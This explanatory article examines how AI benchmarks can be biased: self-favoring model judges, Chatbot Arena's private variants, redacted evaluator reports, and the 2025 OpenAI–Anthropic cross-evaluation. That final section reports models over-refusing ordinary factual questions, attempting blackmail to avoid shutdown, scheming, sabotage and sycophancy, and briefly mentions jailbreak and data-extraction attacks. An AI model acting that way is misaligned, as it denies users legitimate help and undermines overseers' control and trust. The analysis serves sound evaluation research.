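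An evaluator with some human grades can also estimate the bias and subtract it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) estimated the bias in *Play Favorites* using nine older models and more than 5,000 answers that trained people had rated. GPT and Claude judges gave their own families higher scores than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The researchers worked at Amazon, which profits from Claude's sales, so the finding about Claude went against their employer's interest. An evaluator has to estimate the bias on the same kind of task it is grading, because a judge's bias varies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too lenient with its own code in one study and too hard on its own answers in another.

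Evaluators can also use judges from several developers, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

A judge's bias toward its own model family matters more when the models' scores are close. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges each rated their own family between 0.17 and 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did, but GPT-5.4 came first under all three. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, compared Claude, GPT and Gemini models and also used them as judges. Each was somewhat lenient with its own family, again without much effect on the comparison.

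Regrading answers with a judge from another model family can show whether the first judge favored its own family, but only if the answers came from different families. *User as Code* (2026) compared several memory systems with Gemini as the judge, then regraded every answer with Claude. The ranking held, and the leading system's advantage on one test grew from 6.1 to 7.5 points. But Gemini had written the answers for every system, so the unchanged ranking doesn't show whether a Gemini judge would favor Gemini's answers over those of a rival's model.

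### Coding agents that choose themselves as judge

An evaluator may use a biased judge without having chosen it. Many people now ask a coding agent to write their software, including software that tests models, and the agent decides which model grades the answers.

*The Quiet Bundling*, an article in Andy Hall's newsletter, describes three experiments on whether AI coding tools favor their own makers' models. The experiments grew out of a classroom program in which five companies' models debated a question and a "chairman" model summed up. Claude Code wrote the program and kept making Claude the chairman. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex, collecting about 3,600 decisions.

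In the first experiment, the agents graded 25 pieces of Python code. The researchers labeled the code at random as the work of Claude, Codex or a human, or gave no author. They found no meaningful favoritism. Claude rated code labeled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally, Codex slightly preferred its own label, and both preferred code labeled as human-written. Because the labels were random, the experiment tested only the effect of a name and could not detect whether an agent preferred its own style of code.

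In the second experiment, the agents had to add an AI feature to a program. When they had no list of options, Claude chose Anthropic's software tools more than 80% of the time and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

The third experiment is the most relevant to evaluations. Two agents, Codex and Claude, had to appoint models as judges in 30 serious situations, such as certifying an election or ruling on the results of a clinical trial. When they could name any model, both almost always chose their own. The researchers then recommended a competitor, citing a benchmark on which it had supposedly been the most reliable. Codex usually followed the advice, but Claude still chose itself 92% of the time.

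When the researchers ran the same Claude model through the API, without Claude Code, it chose itself only 7% of the time, so the cause appears to be the product rather than the underlying model. Claude Code adds its own instructions and a list of skills, one of which concerns Anthropic's API. In the second experiment, that skill appeared in Claude's reasoning as a reason for choosing Anthropic. The researchers found no such explanation in the third, so they could only guess that the product's instructions had a similar effect there.

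Nothing in the experiments suggests that Anthropic meant Claude Code to choose Claude as a judge. A customer who lets it build a comparison of Claude and GPT could still get a Claude judge without noticing, much as a customer of Google's cloud gets a Gemini judge by default. Evaluators can avoid this by naming the judge in their instructions and checking the finished code. They should also test a judge for bias in the product where they'll use it, since Claude and GPT-4o both behaved very differently through the API.

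### Checking Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic compared how evenly six models treat opposing political views, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. One request in a pair might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health policy and the other for an argument for the Republicans'. Claude read both answers and decided whether one was better or they were similarly helpful. A model's score is the share of pairs that Claude judged similarly helpful.

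| Model | Even-handedness, graded by Claude |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude scored two rivals above itself, so the test isn't simply advertising, but Claude may still have scored itself a few points too high. Its lead over GPT-5 is 5 or 6 points, not much more than the 4 points by which GPT-5 overrated itself on HealthBench. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a lead this small needs checking with another judge.

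Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 regrade the answers to a sample of 250 pairs. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders had agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. This shows that the models are consistent, but two models can also agree because they share a mistake.

The 92% is also less impressive than it looks. Both judges called most pairs even-handed, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

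**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which accompanies the published test, reports a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders. With 92% observed agreement, that implies about 82% agreement by chance, so the two graders got only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The closer agreement between the two Claude models is a reason not to count a second Claude grader as an independent check. Anthropic cautions that kappa is hard to interpret when most pairs fall into one class, and prefers the comparison with humans.

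The judges differed most over Llama 4. In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic says it examined these cases by hand and found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude had failed. In some pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but never made the argument the user had asked for. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

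On these cases, Claude's verdicts fit Anthropic's written definition better, since the definition requires similar depth, engagement and evidence on both sides. The disagreement therefore looks more like a difference in standards than favoritism toward Claude, but it still makes Llama's 66% depend heavily on who applies the definition. Anthropic also wrote that definition and had been training Claude to be even-handed, which could have helped Claude with any judge.

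The regrade cannot show whether Claude or GPT-5 did better, because both judges were also among the models being compared. It also cannot confirm the order of the top four models, because their scores span only 3 points and, with 250 pairs, a score of 95% has a standard error of 1.4 points.

System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, were another possible source of bias besides the judge. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which included an instruction to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic disclosed this and said that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

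Anthropic still uses the test, and in a 2026 post on elections it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone can repeat the 2025 comparison, because Anthropic published the requests and the judge's instructions. A good repeat would give every model the same system prompt and add a judge from a company with no model in the comparison, such as Mistral. It would then calculate how much higher Claude scores Claude models than the other judges do, and subtract the same difference for rival models.

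## Checking what was published and what was held back

An evaluator can choose a fair test, run every model properly, grade the answers without bias and still mislead readers by publishing only some of the results. Suppose a company's model and a rival's are equally good, and the company compares them on 20 tests. Chance will put the company's model ahead on about ten. If the company publishes only those results, every score is accurate, but the rival appears to lose every test.

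A company can also leave out a rival that beats it, or publish the flaws it finds in a rival's product but not those in its own. It can also test several versions of its own model and report only the one that scores highest. The best-documented case involves this last practice and comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that no developer owns.

### Twenty-seven private versions before Llama 4

Developers can enter unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under invented names, let visitors vote on them and then decide which one to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had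 none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

Picking the best of many equally good versions inflates a score for the same reason as picking the better of two runs, but by more. On Chatbot Arena, the luck comes from the limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all *n* versions score less than *z* standard deviations above their true level is

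**P(best < *z*) = Φ(*z*)^*n***

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single version does. Φ(2) is 97.72%, so one version has only a 2.3% chance of scoring two standard deviations too high. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard deviations above its true level.

The number of votes determines how many points that is. Against an equal opponent, a win rate from *N* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*N*. Each percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the rating has a standard error of about 347/√*N*.

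| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

If 27 identical models each received 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring one would gain 22 points from luck, more than the 5- to 20-point leads that developers have boasted about.

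Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere, without telling the organizers that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The 95% ranges were about ±21 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a developer that could discard the lower score would have gained four places.

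They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. A developer that picks the higher-scoring of two such versions gets a model that Arena's visitors prefer, though it may be no better at anything else.

The Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version. When the organizers added the released version, it ranked 32nd. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* notes that the paper it covers appeared only weeks after critics accused Meta of gaming benchmarks.

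### Arena's reply

Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, denied having a secret policy. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It did not dispute the count of 27. It objected mainly to the size of the effect.

Singh and colleagues estimated from simulations that testing 10 variants could raise a score by about 100 points, and that testing 20 could raise it by about 50. Arena replied that the larger figure came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The multipliers in the table support this objection. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires 27, while the noise in the Aya experiment was about 11. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,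 close to the 14 in the table.

Arena also said that the bias quickly falls to zero as new votes arrive. It does eventually disappear, but "quickly" is doubtful. Arena used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. At that point, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 16 points too high. After another 2,000 votes, its rating would still be 8 points too high if Arena pooled all the votes, because half of them would be the votes used to choose that version. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the bias immediately.

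Arena announced that if more than 10 models had been tested privately in parallel, it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Google's 10 variants would have fallen just below that threshold. Arena also promised to label retired models more clearly. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, which was to publish every variant's score permanently. They had also suggested limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. With three equally good variants, the best score would be only about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average.

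Private testing also gives a developer more of the questions that visitors ask. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. But the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those that only have downloadable weights (29.7%). Together they make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

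The data may be valuable for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena's questions helps a model with similar questions, but it doesn't measure how many places the model would gain on the leaderboard.

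### What Cohere's stake changes

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its competitors. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

Cohere's stake is a good reason to be careful with the researchers' choices, such as which of Arena's practices they examined and which numbers they emphasized. Two examples are the 100-point estimate and their statement that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 68 times as much Arena data as several leading academic and nonprofit labs. Large companies develop more models, so some of that difference has nothing to do with favoritism.

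The stake matters much less for the count of Meta's variants, because Arena has the full records and didn't give a different number. It doesn't affect the selection arithmetic, which anyone can repeat. Arena also had an interest in the dispute, because the ranking is its product.

Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues report four private variants from Cohere between January and March, all for their experiment. Arena's count includes vision models and covers a longer period, so both numbers could be right. Even if Cohere had benefited from private testing, the best of many scores would still overstate a model's performance.

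### When the tested company controls the report

Outside evaluators with no model to sell may still need a developer's permission to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

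The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside more than one lab at a time. Another source told Reuters that the information a lab wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from firms new to its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It usually cut only confidential details, and evaluators could disclose when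 the cuts were large.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic kept the right to redact some sensitive information.

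METR's reports show how differently such rights can work in practice. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's October 20 review, which was written under older terms. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), says that Anthropic did neither and that the reviewers made only small changes after its comments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on November 5, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had seen much more confidential material, so there was more to redact.

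METR could still state its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of its conclusions were unfavorable to Anthropic. In a second November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion.

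Readers can't check conclusions that rest on redacted evidence. A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies to a particular redaction. Redactions also complicate comparisons between companies. If one developer removes unfavorable evidence from an evaluator's report and another leaves it in, the more open company may look worse.

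### Flaws found in a rival's product

A company that discovers a security flaw in a rival's product has to decide when to tell the public. Early publication embarrasses the rival and may help attackers, while a long delay leaves users unaware of the danger. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, limits this discretion with a deadline it announced in advance. It publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw to the software's maker, whether or not a fix is ready.

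A company that is about to release a fix can get 14 days beyond Project Zero's usual 90. If it fixes the flaw within the 90 days, Project Zero normally waits another 30 before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. The deadline is only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 the team began to announce, within a week of each report, the company and product involved and the date the deadline would expire, so outsiders can now notice if a promised disclosure never appears.

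In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before its rival Microsoft was scheduled to fix it, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Microsoft called the decision a "gotcha", and Google introduced the 14-day extension the next month.

Google applies the same deadline to its own products. Ryan Schoen of Project Zero published figures in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) for flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021 and that companies had since fixed:

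| Maker of the software | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| All, including others | 346 | 84% | 61 |

Google was faster than Apple and Microsoft overall, which might make a competitor suspicious, but it wasn't faster in every comparison. Fixes for its Pixel phones took 72 days on average, the same as for Samsung's phones and slightly longer than for Apple's iPhones. In November 2022 Project Zero also criticized Android phone makers, including Google, for failing to pass on fixes that the chip designer Arm had released months before.

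A deadline determines when a team publishes, but not which products it examines. Of the 376 flaws in Schoen's full count, 26% were in Microsoft's products, 23% in Apple's and 16% in Google's. These shares may reflect where the most dangerous flaws were, or which products the team preferred to study.

AI developers have no shared public deadline for publishing flaws they find in one another's models, though some have followed the software security custom of waiting 90 days after reporting a flaw. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal text from its training data. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. In 2024, Microsoft warned other developers before it published Skeleton Key, a prompting technique that bypassed safeguards in several companies' models. OpenAI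 and Anthropic agreed to publish their 2025 tests of each other's models at the same time.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the large American developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats privately with one another. The agreement can help them fix problems, but it doesn't oblige them to tell the public. OpenAI's 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other organizations' software leaves the publication date open by default.

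A fixed deadline suits ordinary software better than AI models. A programmer can often repair faulty code completely, but a developer may only be able to make a trick work less often on a model. The same trick may also work on the finder's own model, so a company that reports such a flaw in a rival's model should test its own model in the same way and publish both results.

### The law on comparisons

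In the United States, a company can sue a competitor under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act for false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising, whether about the advertiser's product or someone else's. The company suing generally has to show that the statement could influence buyers and was likely to harm its business. Vague boasts such as "the smartest model" are usually safe because nobody can prove them true or false, but a benchmark score is specific enough to test.

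A competitor that sues over an advertisement normally has to prove that the advertised claim is false. But if the advertisement says that tests prove the claim, the competitor can win by showing that the tests were unreliable or did not establish it. In *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld an order against advertisements saying that tests proved Quaker State's motor oil protected engines better. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster, but not that it reduced wear.

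An AI company could probably safely state that its model scored 0.3 points higher than a rival's on a named test, if the figure is accurate. It would be riskier to say that the test proves its model is better at programming, since the lead might come from noise or the harness.

Scientific papers get more legal protection than advertisements. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sponsored a study comparing its lung treatment for premature babies with a competitor's. The competitor sued, claiming that the researchers had left out data favorable to its product. The court dismissed the case, holding that it should not settle a scientific dispute when the authors had described their data and methods accurately. The sponsor could also promote the paper's conclusions. AI developers often publish research findings and sales claims in the same announcement, so it may be unclear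 which rule applies.

The European Union's Directive 2006/114/EC allows comparative advertising if it isn't misleading and objectively compares "material, relevant, verifiable and representative features" of the products. In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser that leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where and how to check it. Advertisements based on a private benchmark such as CursorBench could have difficulty meeting this requirement, because the public can see the scores but not the tasks.

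In a 2017 case, Carrefour had compared prices in its own large stores with prices in a rival's smaller ones. The court held that such a comparison could be misleading unless the advertisement itself made the difference in store size clear. By analogy, a company that compares its own model at maximum effort with a rival's at the default setting should say so next to the scores. National courts can also require an advertiser to produce evidence for its claims, and can treat the claims as inaccurate if it doesn't.

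No well-known court decision addresses whether one AI developer's benchmark comparison with another was false advertising. The closest example is a US Federal Trade Commission case from 2025 against Workado, which advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the commission, the tool was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent tests. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without good evidence. The case concerned Workado's claims about its own product, and was brought by a regulator rather than a competitor. Developers may hesitate to sue one another because a lawsuit could expose their own unpublished tests.

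### Signs of selective reporting

- **A test disappears.** Compare the list of tests with the one in the company's previous launch. If a test is missing, check who leads it now and whether the company explained the change.
- **The strongest rival is absent**, or an older version of its model appears instead. Another leaderboard from the same week usually shows which models the evaluator could have included.
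- **The tested version isn't for sale.** Words such as "experimental" in a model's name are a warning, as they were with Llama 4.
- **The number of attempts is missing.** A reader who knows how many versions a company tried, and how noisy the test is, can estimate how much luck contributed to the best score.
- **Only an average appears.** An average over ten tests can hide a bad result on the one that matters to the reader, and the company may have chosen the ten after seeing the scores.
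- **The company describes its rival's failures in more detail than its own.** Look for the same examples, error rates and severity ratings for both models.
- **Nobody says who could edit the report.** An independent evaluator should state whether the developer had a right to veto or redact it, whether it used that right, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions.
- **The company wins everything.** If two models are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of winning all ten is 1 in 1,024. Real tests overlap, so a clean sweep is less surprising than that, but between two closely matched models it should make a reader ask how many other tests the company ran.

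## A worked case: OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. They published the results simultaneously on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called the exchange the first major exercise of its kind between two labs. Each company had a stake in the results, and each disclosed weaknesses in its own tests.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then used in ChatGPT. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and the companies have since replaced them, so a buyer can learn little from the results about what either company sells in late 2026.

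The companies wanted to see what harmful things a model might attempt under pressure, not whose models were more capable. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as separating what a model might attempt in such situations from how often they would arise in real life.

### What each side found

OpenAI tested whether a model keeps following its operator's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. It tried to trick models into answering harmful requests, for example by rephrasing them as questions about the past. It also asked factual questions with web browsing switched off, and used 13 scenarios that tempted a model to break a rule and then lie about it, a behavior OpenAI calls scheming. OpenAI designed these scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, and ran each one 100 times per model.

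Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. Claude-based agents produced thousands of them, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. The researchers also wrote fictional situations in which a model could choose to blackmail someone or leak documents. An "investigator" agent then examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

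| Behavior tested | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
| Resisting disguised harmful requests | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above Claude, mostly because of grading errors |
| Answering factual questions | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made more mistakes |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly |
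| Helping with crime and terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude or o3 |
| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model tried it at least sometimes; o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% |
| Subtle sabotage | Anthropic | Claude succeeded more often, mainly because it was the more capable agent |
| Refusing when it shouldn't | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |

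The two blackmail percentages come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*.

Each company published results that favored the other. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most of what it measured. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following the operator when the user wanted something else, slightly ahead of o3.

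The results for o4-mini are the best evidence that the exchange was worth doing. The model did well when OpenAI tested it with harmful requests disguised by tricks such as codes, translations and distracting rules. But it did badly when Anthropic gave it operator instructions that encouraged it to comply, then made most of the harmful requests directly. A company that used only OpenAI's method could have concluded that o4-mini was hard to misuse.

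### The choice of tests

Each company chose its own tests, but several of OpenAI's probably put its own models at a disadvantage. OpenAI found the prompts for its test of conflicting instructions by attacking its own models, then gave the same prompts to Claude. It developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. It also used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were difficult for ChatGPT.

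A test built from one model's failures is hardest on that model and related models, as with the filter in Humanity's Last Exam. This may partly explain Claude's narrow lead over o3 on conflicting instructions. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios have the same problem, since the researchers designed them with Claude's tendencies in mind, according to IBTimes UK. The low rates for o3 and o4-mini may therefore make OpenAI's models look less prone to blackmail than they are.

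OpenAI favored its own models by drawing the 60 questions for the disguised requests from areas that its own policies prohibit. Anthropic has its own policies, so Claude could lose points wherever the two companies' rules differ. OpenAI's examples of failures include answers from both Claude models to a question about which tactics had been most effective at promoting racism in the past. Opus 4 gave much the same answer a history teacher might have given, listing tactics such as segregation laws, propaganda and biased textbooks, and adding that understanding them helps to prevent a repetition.

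### Access and running

Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models, so the results reflect the models more than the products customers used. OpenAI tested Claude through the public API. Anthropic had a little less access than it needed, because some of its tests involve writing the beginning of a model's reply, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outsiders do. Anthropic also left out one of OpenAI's strongest models, o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power. It did so because o3-pro didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best, which doesn't look like favoritism.

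After the tests but before the results were published, news came out that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reported that the cutoff affected a different team at OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was unrelated to the testing. That may be true, but OpenAI published its findings on Claude a few weeks after seeing how quickly Anthropic could withdraw access.

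Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-based harness that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended way of using its API. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* notes that Anthropic acknowledged this may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools. On a safety test, that disadvantage can make a model look safer, because a model that struggles with the tools may fail to complete the sabotage. In Anthropic's own sabotage results, for example, o4-mini looked relatively effective once the researchers took its weaker general skills into account.

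OpenAI's customers can give its models instructions in a "developer message" as well as in the system prompt. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the feature out of its main comparison. In a test where the model plays a math tutor who must not give away the answer, adding the developer message raised GPT-4.1's score above 75% and o3's above 98%. Leaving it out made the conditions more equal but gave OpenAI's models lower scores than customers could get with it. OpenAI reported both results, so readers can choose which comparison to use.

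The scheming results also depend heavily on which scenarios OpenAI used. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average rate below 25% for every model, but OpenAI warned that a few extreme scenarios could dominate an average. If a model's rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over 13 scenarios has a standard error of 30/√13, or 8.3 points, no matter how many times the evaluator runs each one. Similarly, Anthropic's 50 investigations would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of missing a fault that appears in 2% of investigations.

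Models sometimes noticed they were being tested. OpenAI quotes reasoning from Opus 4 and o3 in which each suspects a trap. Either model might have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real, and neither company could say how much worse.

### Grading

OpenAI's automated grader made mistakes on every model in its test of disguised requests, but more often on Claude. It recognized blunt refusals but tended to fail answers that politely redirected the user. In one prompt, a landlord wanted to keep out families, old people and disabled people without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to choose tenants lawfully.

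The scoring rule magnified such mistakes. OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of the 60 questions, or roughly 1,200 attempts, and its main score covered only the most harmful tenth of the answers to each question, about 120 in all. Suppose a model answers everything safely but the grader wrongly gives 36 answers, 3% of the total, the worst possible mark. If no question accounts for more than two of them, all 36 count toward the main score, which falls from 100% to 70%.

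OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading errors. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since the uncorrected result was better for its business. But it only described the correction and didn't provide a corrected score, so anyone who copies the numbers into another table will copy the errors too.

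The factual questions raised a different problem, because the ranking depended on how heavily a wrong answer should count against a model. On SimpleQA, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but Claude answered far fewer questions. Suppose one model gets 45 of 100 questions right, gets 45 wrong and refuses 10, while a second gets 15 right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 70. The first has three times as many right answers and three times as many wrong ones. The second scores higher if a wrong answer loses more points than a right answer gains.

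OpenAI said it preferred a refusal to a wrong answer, yet it emphasized Claude's refusals as the concern. Zaremba was more even-handed, telling Zeff that OpenAI's models should probably refuse more and Anthropic's should probably answer more.

Anthropic used Claude to conduct many of the conversations and to summarize and score them, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. Same-family lift would normally help Claude. If it did so here, o3's real advantage over Opus 4 was larger than Anthropic reported, and the gap between Claude and the weaker GPT models was smaller. This bias can't account for the worst findings, though. In one conversation that began with a question about security at sports events, GPT-4.1 ended up supplying formulas for explosives, which a reader can recognize as a failure without relying on Claude's score.

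### Publication

Because the companies published in parallel, neither could wait to see how harshly the other had treated it and then edit its own report in response, unless they exchanged drafts. OpenAI's report doesn't mention whether they did.

OpenAI advised people to read both reports, and discrepancies in the press coverage show why. Zeff wrote that the research had not directly studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong or deluded. That was true of OpenAI's tests, but Anthropic did study sycophancy and found it most often in GPT-4.1 and its own Opus 4. VentureBeat wrote that both companies had used SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, but it does not appear in OpenAI's report.

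By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5. OpenAI wrote in its report that the new model was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, which were much of what the two companies had criticized in its older models. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 in the exchange, so readers had a rival's findings about the older models but only OpenAI's own account of the improvements.

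### What reciprocity can correct

Suppose OpenAI's model is really *d* points better than Anthropic's on some behavior. OpenAI's test adds a bias of *a* points in favor of OpenAI, and Anthropic's test adds *b* points in favor of Anthropic. The two tests show leads of *d* + *a* and *d* − *b*, and their average is

**average lead = *d* + (*a* − *b*)/2**

If the two biases are equal, they cancel. Even if they aren't, the true difference lies between the two results, as long as each test favors its owner and chance errors are small. This is an advantage over a one-sided comparison, which gives only one end of the range.

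The results of the 2025 exchange can't be compared directly, because the companies mostly tested different behaviors on different scales, and some of the tests seem to have favored the other company's models. If they repeated the exchange, each company could write its own test of the same behavior, such as willingness to help with a cyberattack, and run it on both companies' models with the same scoring scale. A large difference between the two tests' results would then be informative in itself.

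### The danger of mutual leniency

Testing each other's models discourages companies from exaggerating a rival's faults, because the rival can do the same in return. It can also discourage them from reporting real faults.

A simple model shows when. In each round of testing, a company gains *g* by publishing a damaging fault in its rival's model and loses *c* when the rival publishes one about its own. If both keep quiet, neither gains or loses anything. If one of them publishes, assume that both do so in every later round. The one that breaks the silence gets *g* now and *g* − *c* in each round after that. With a probability *δ* of another round each time, its expected total is

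***g* + (*g* − *c*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) = (*g* − *δc*)/(1 − *δ*)**

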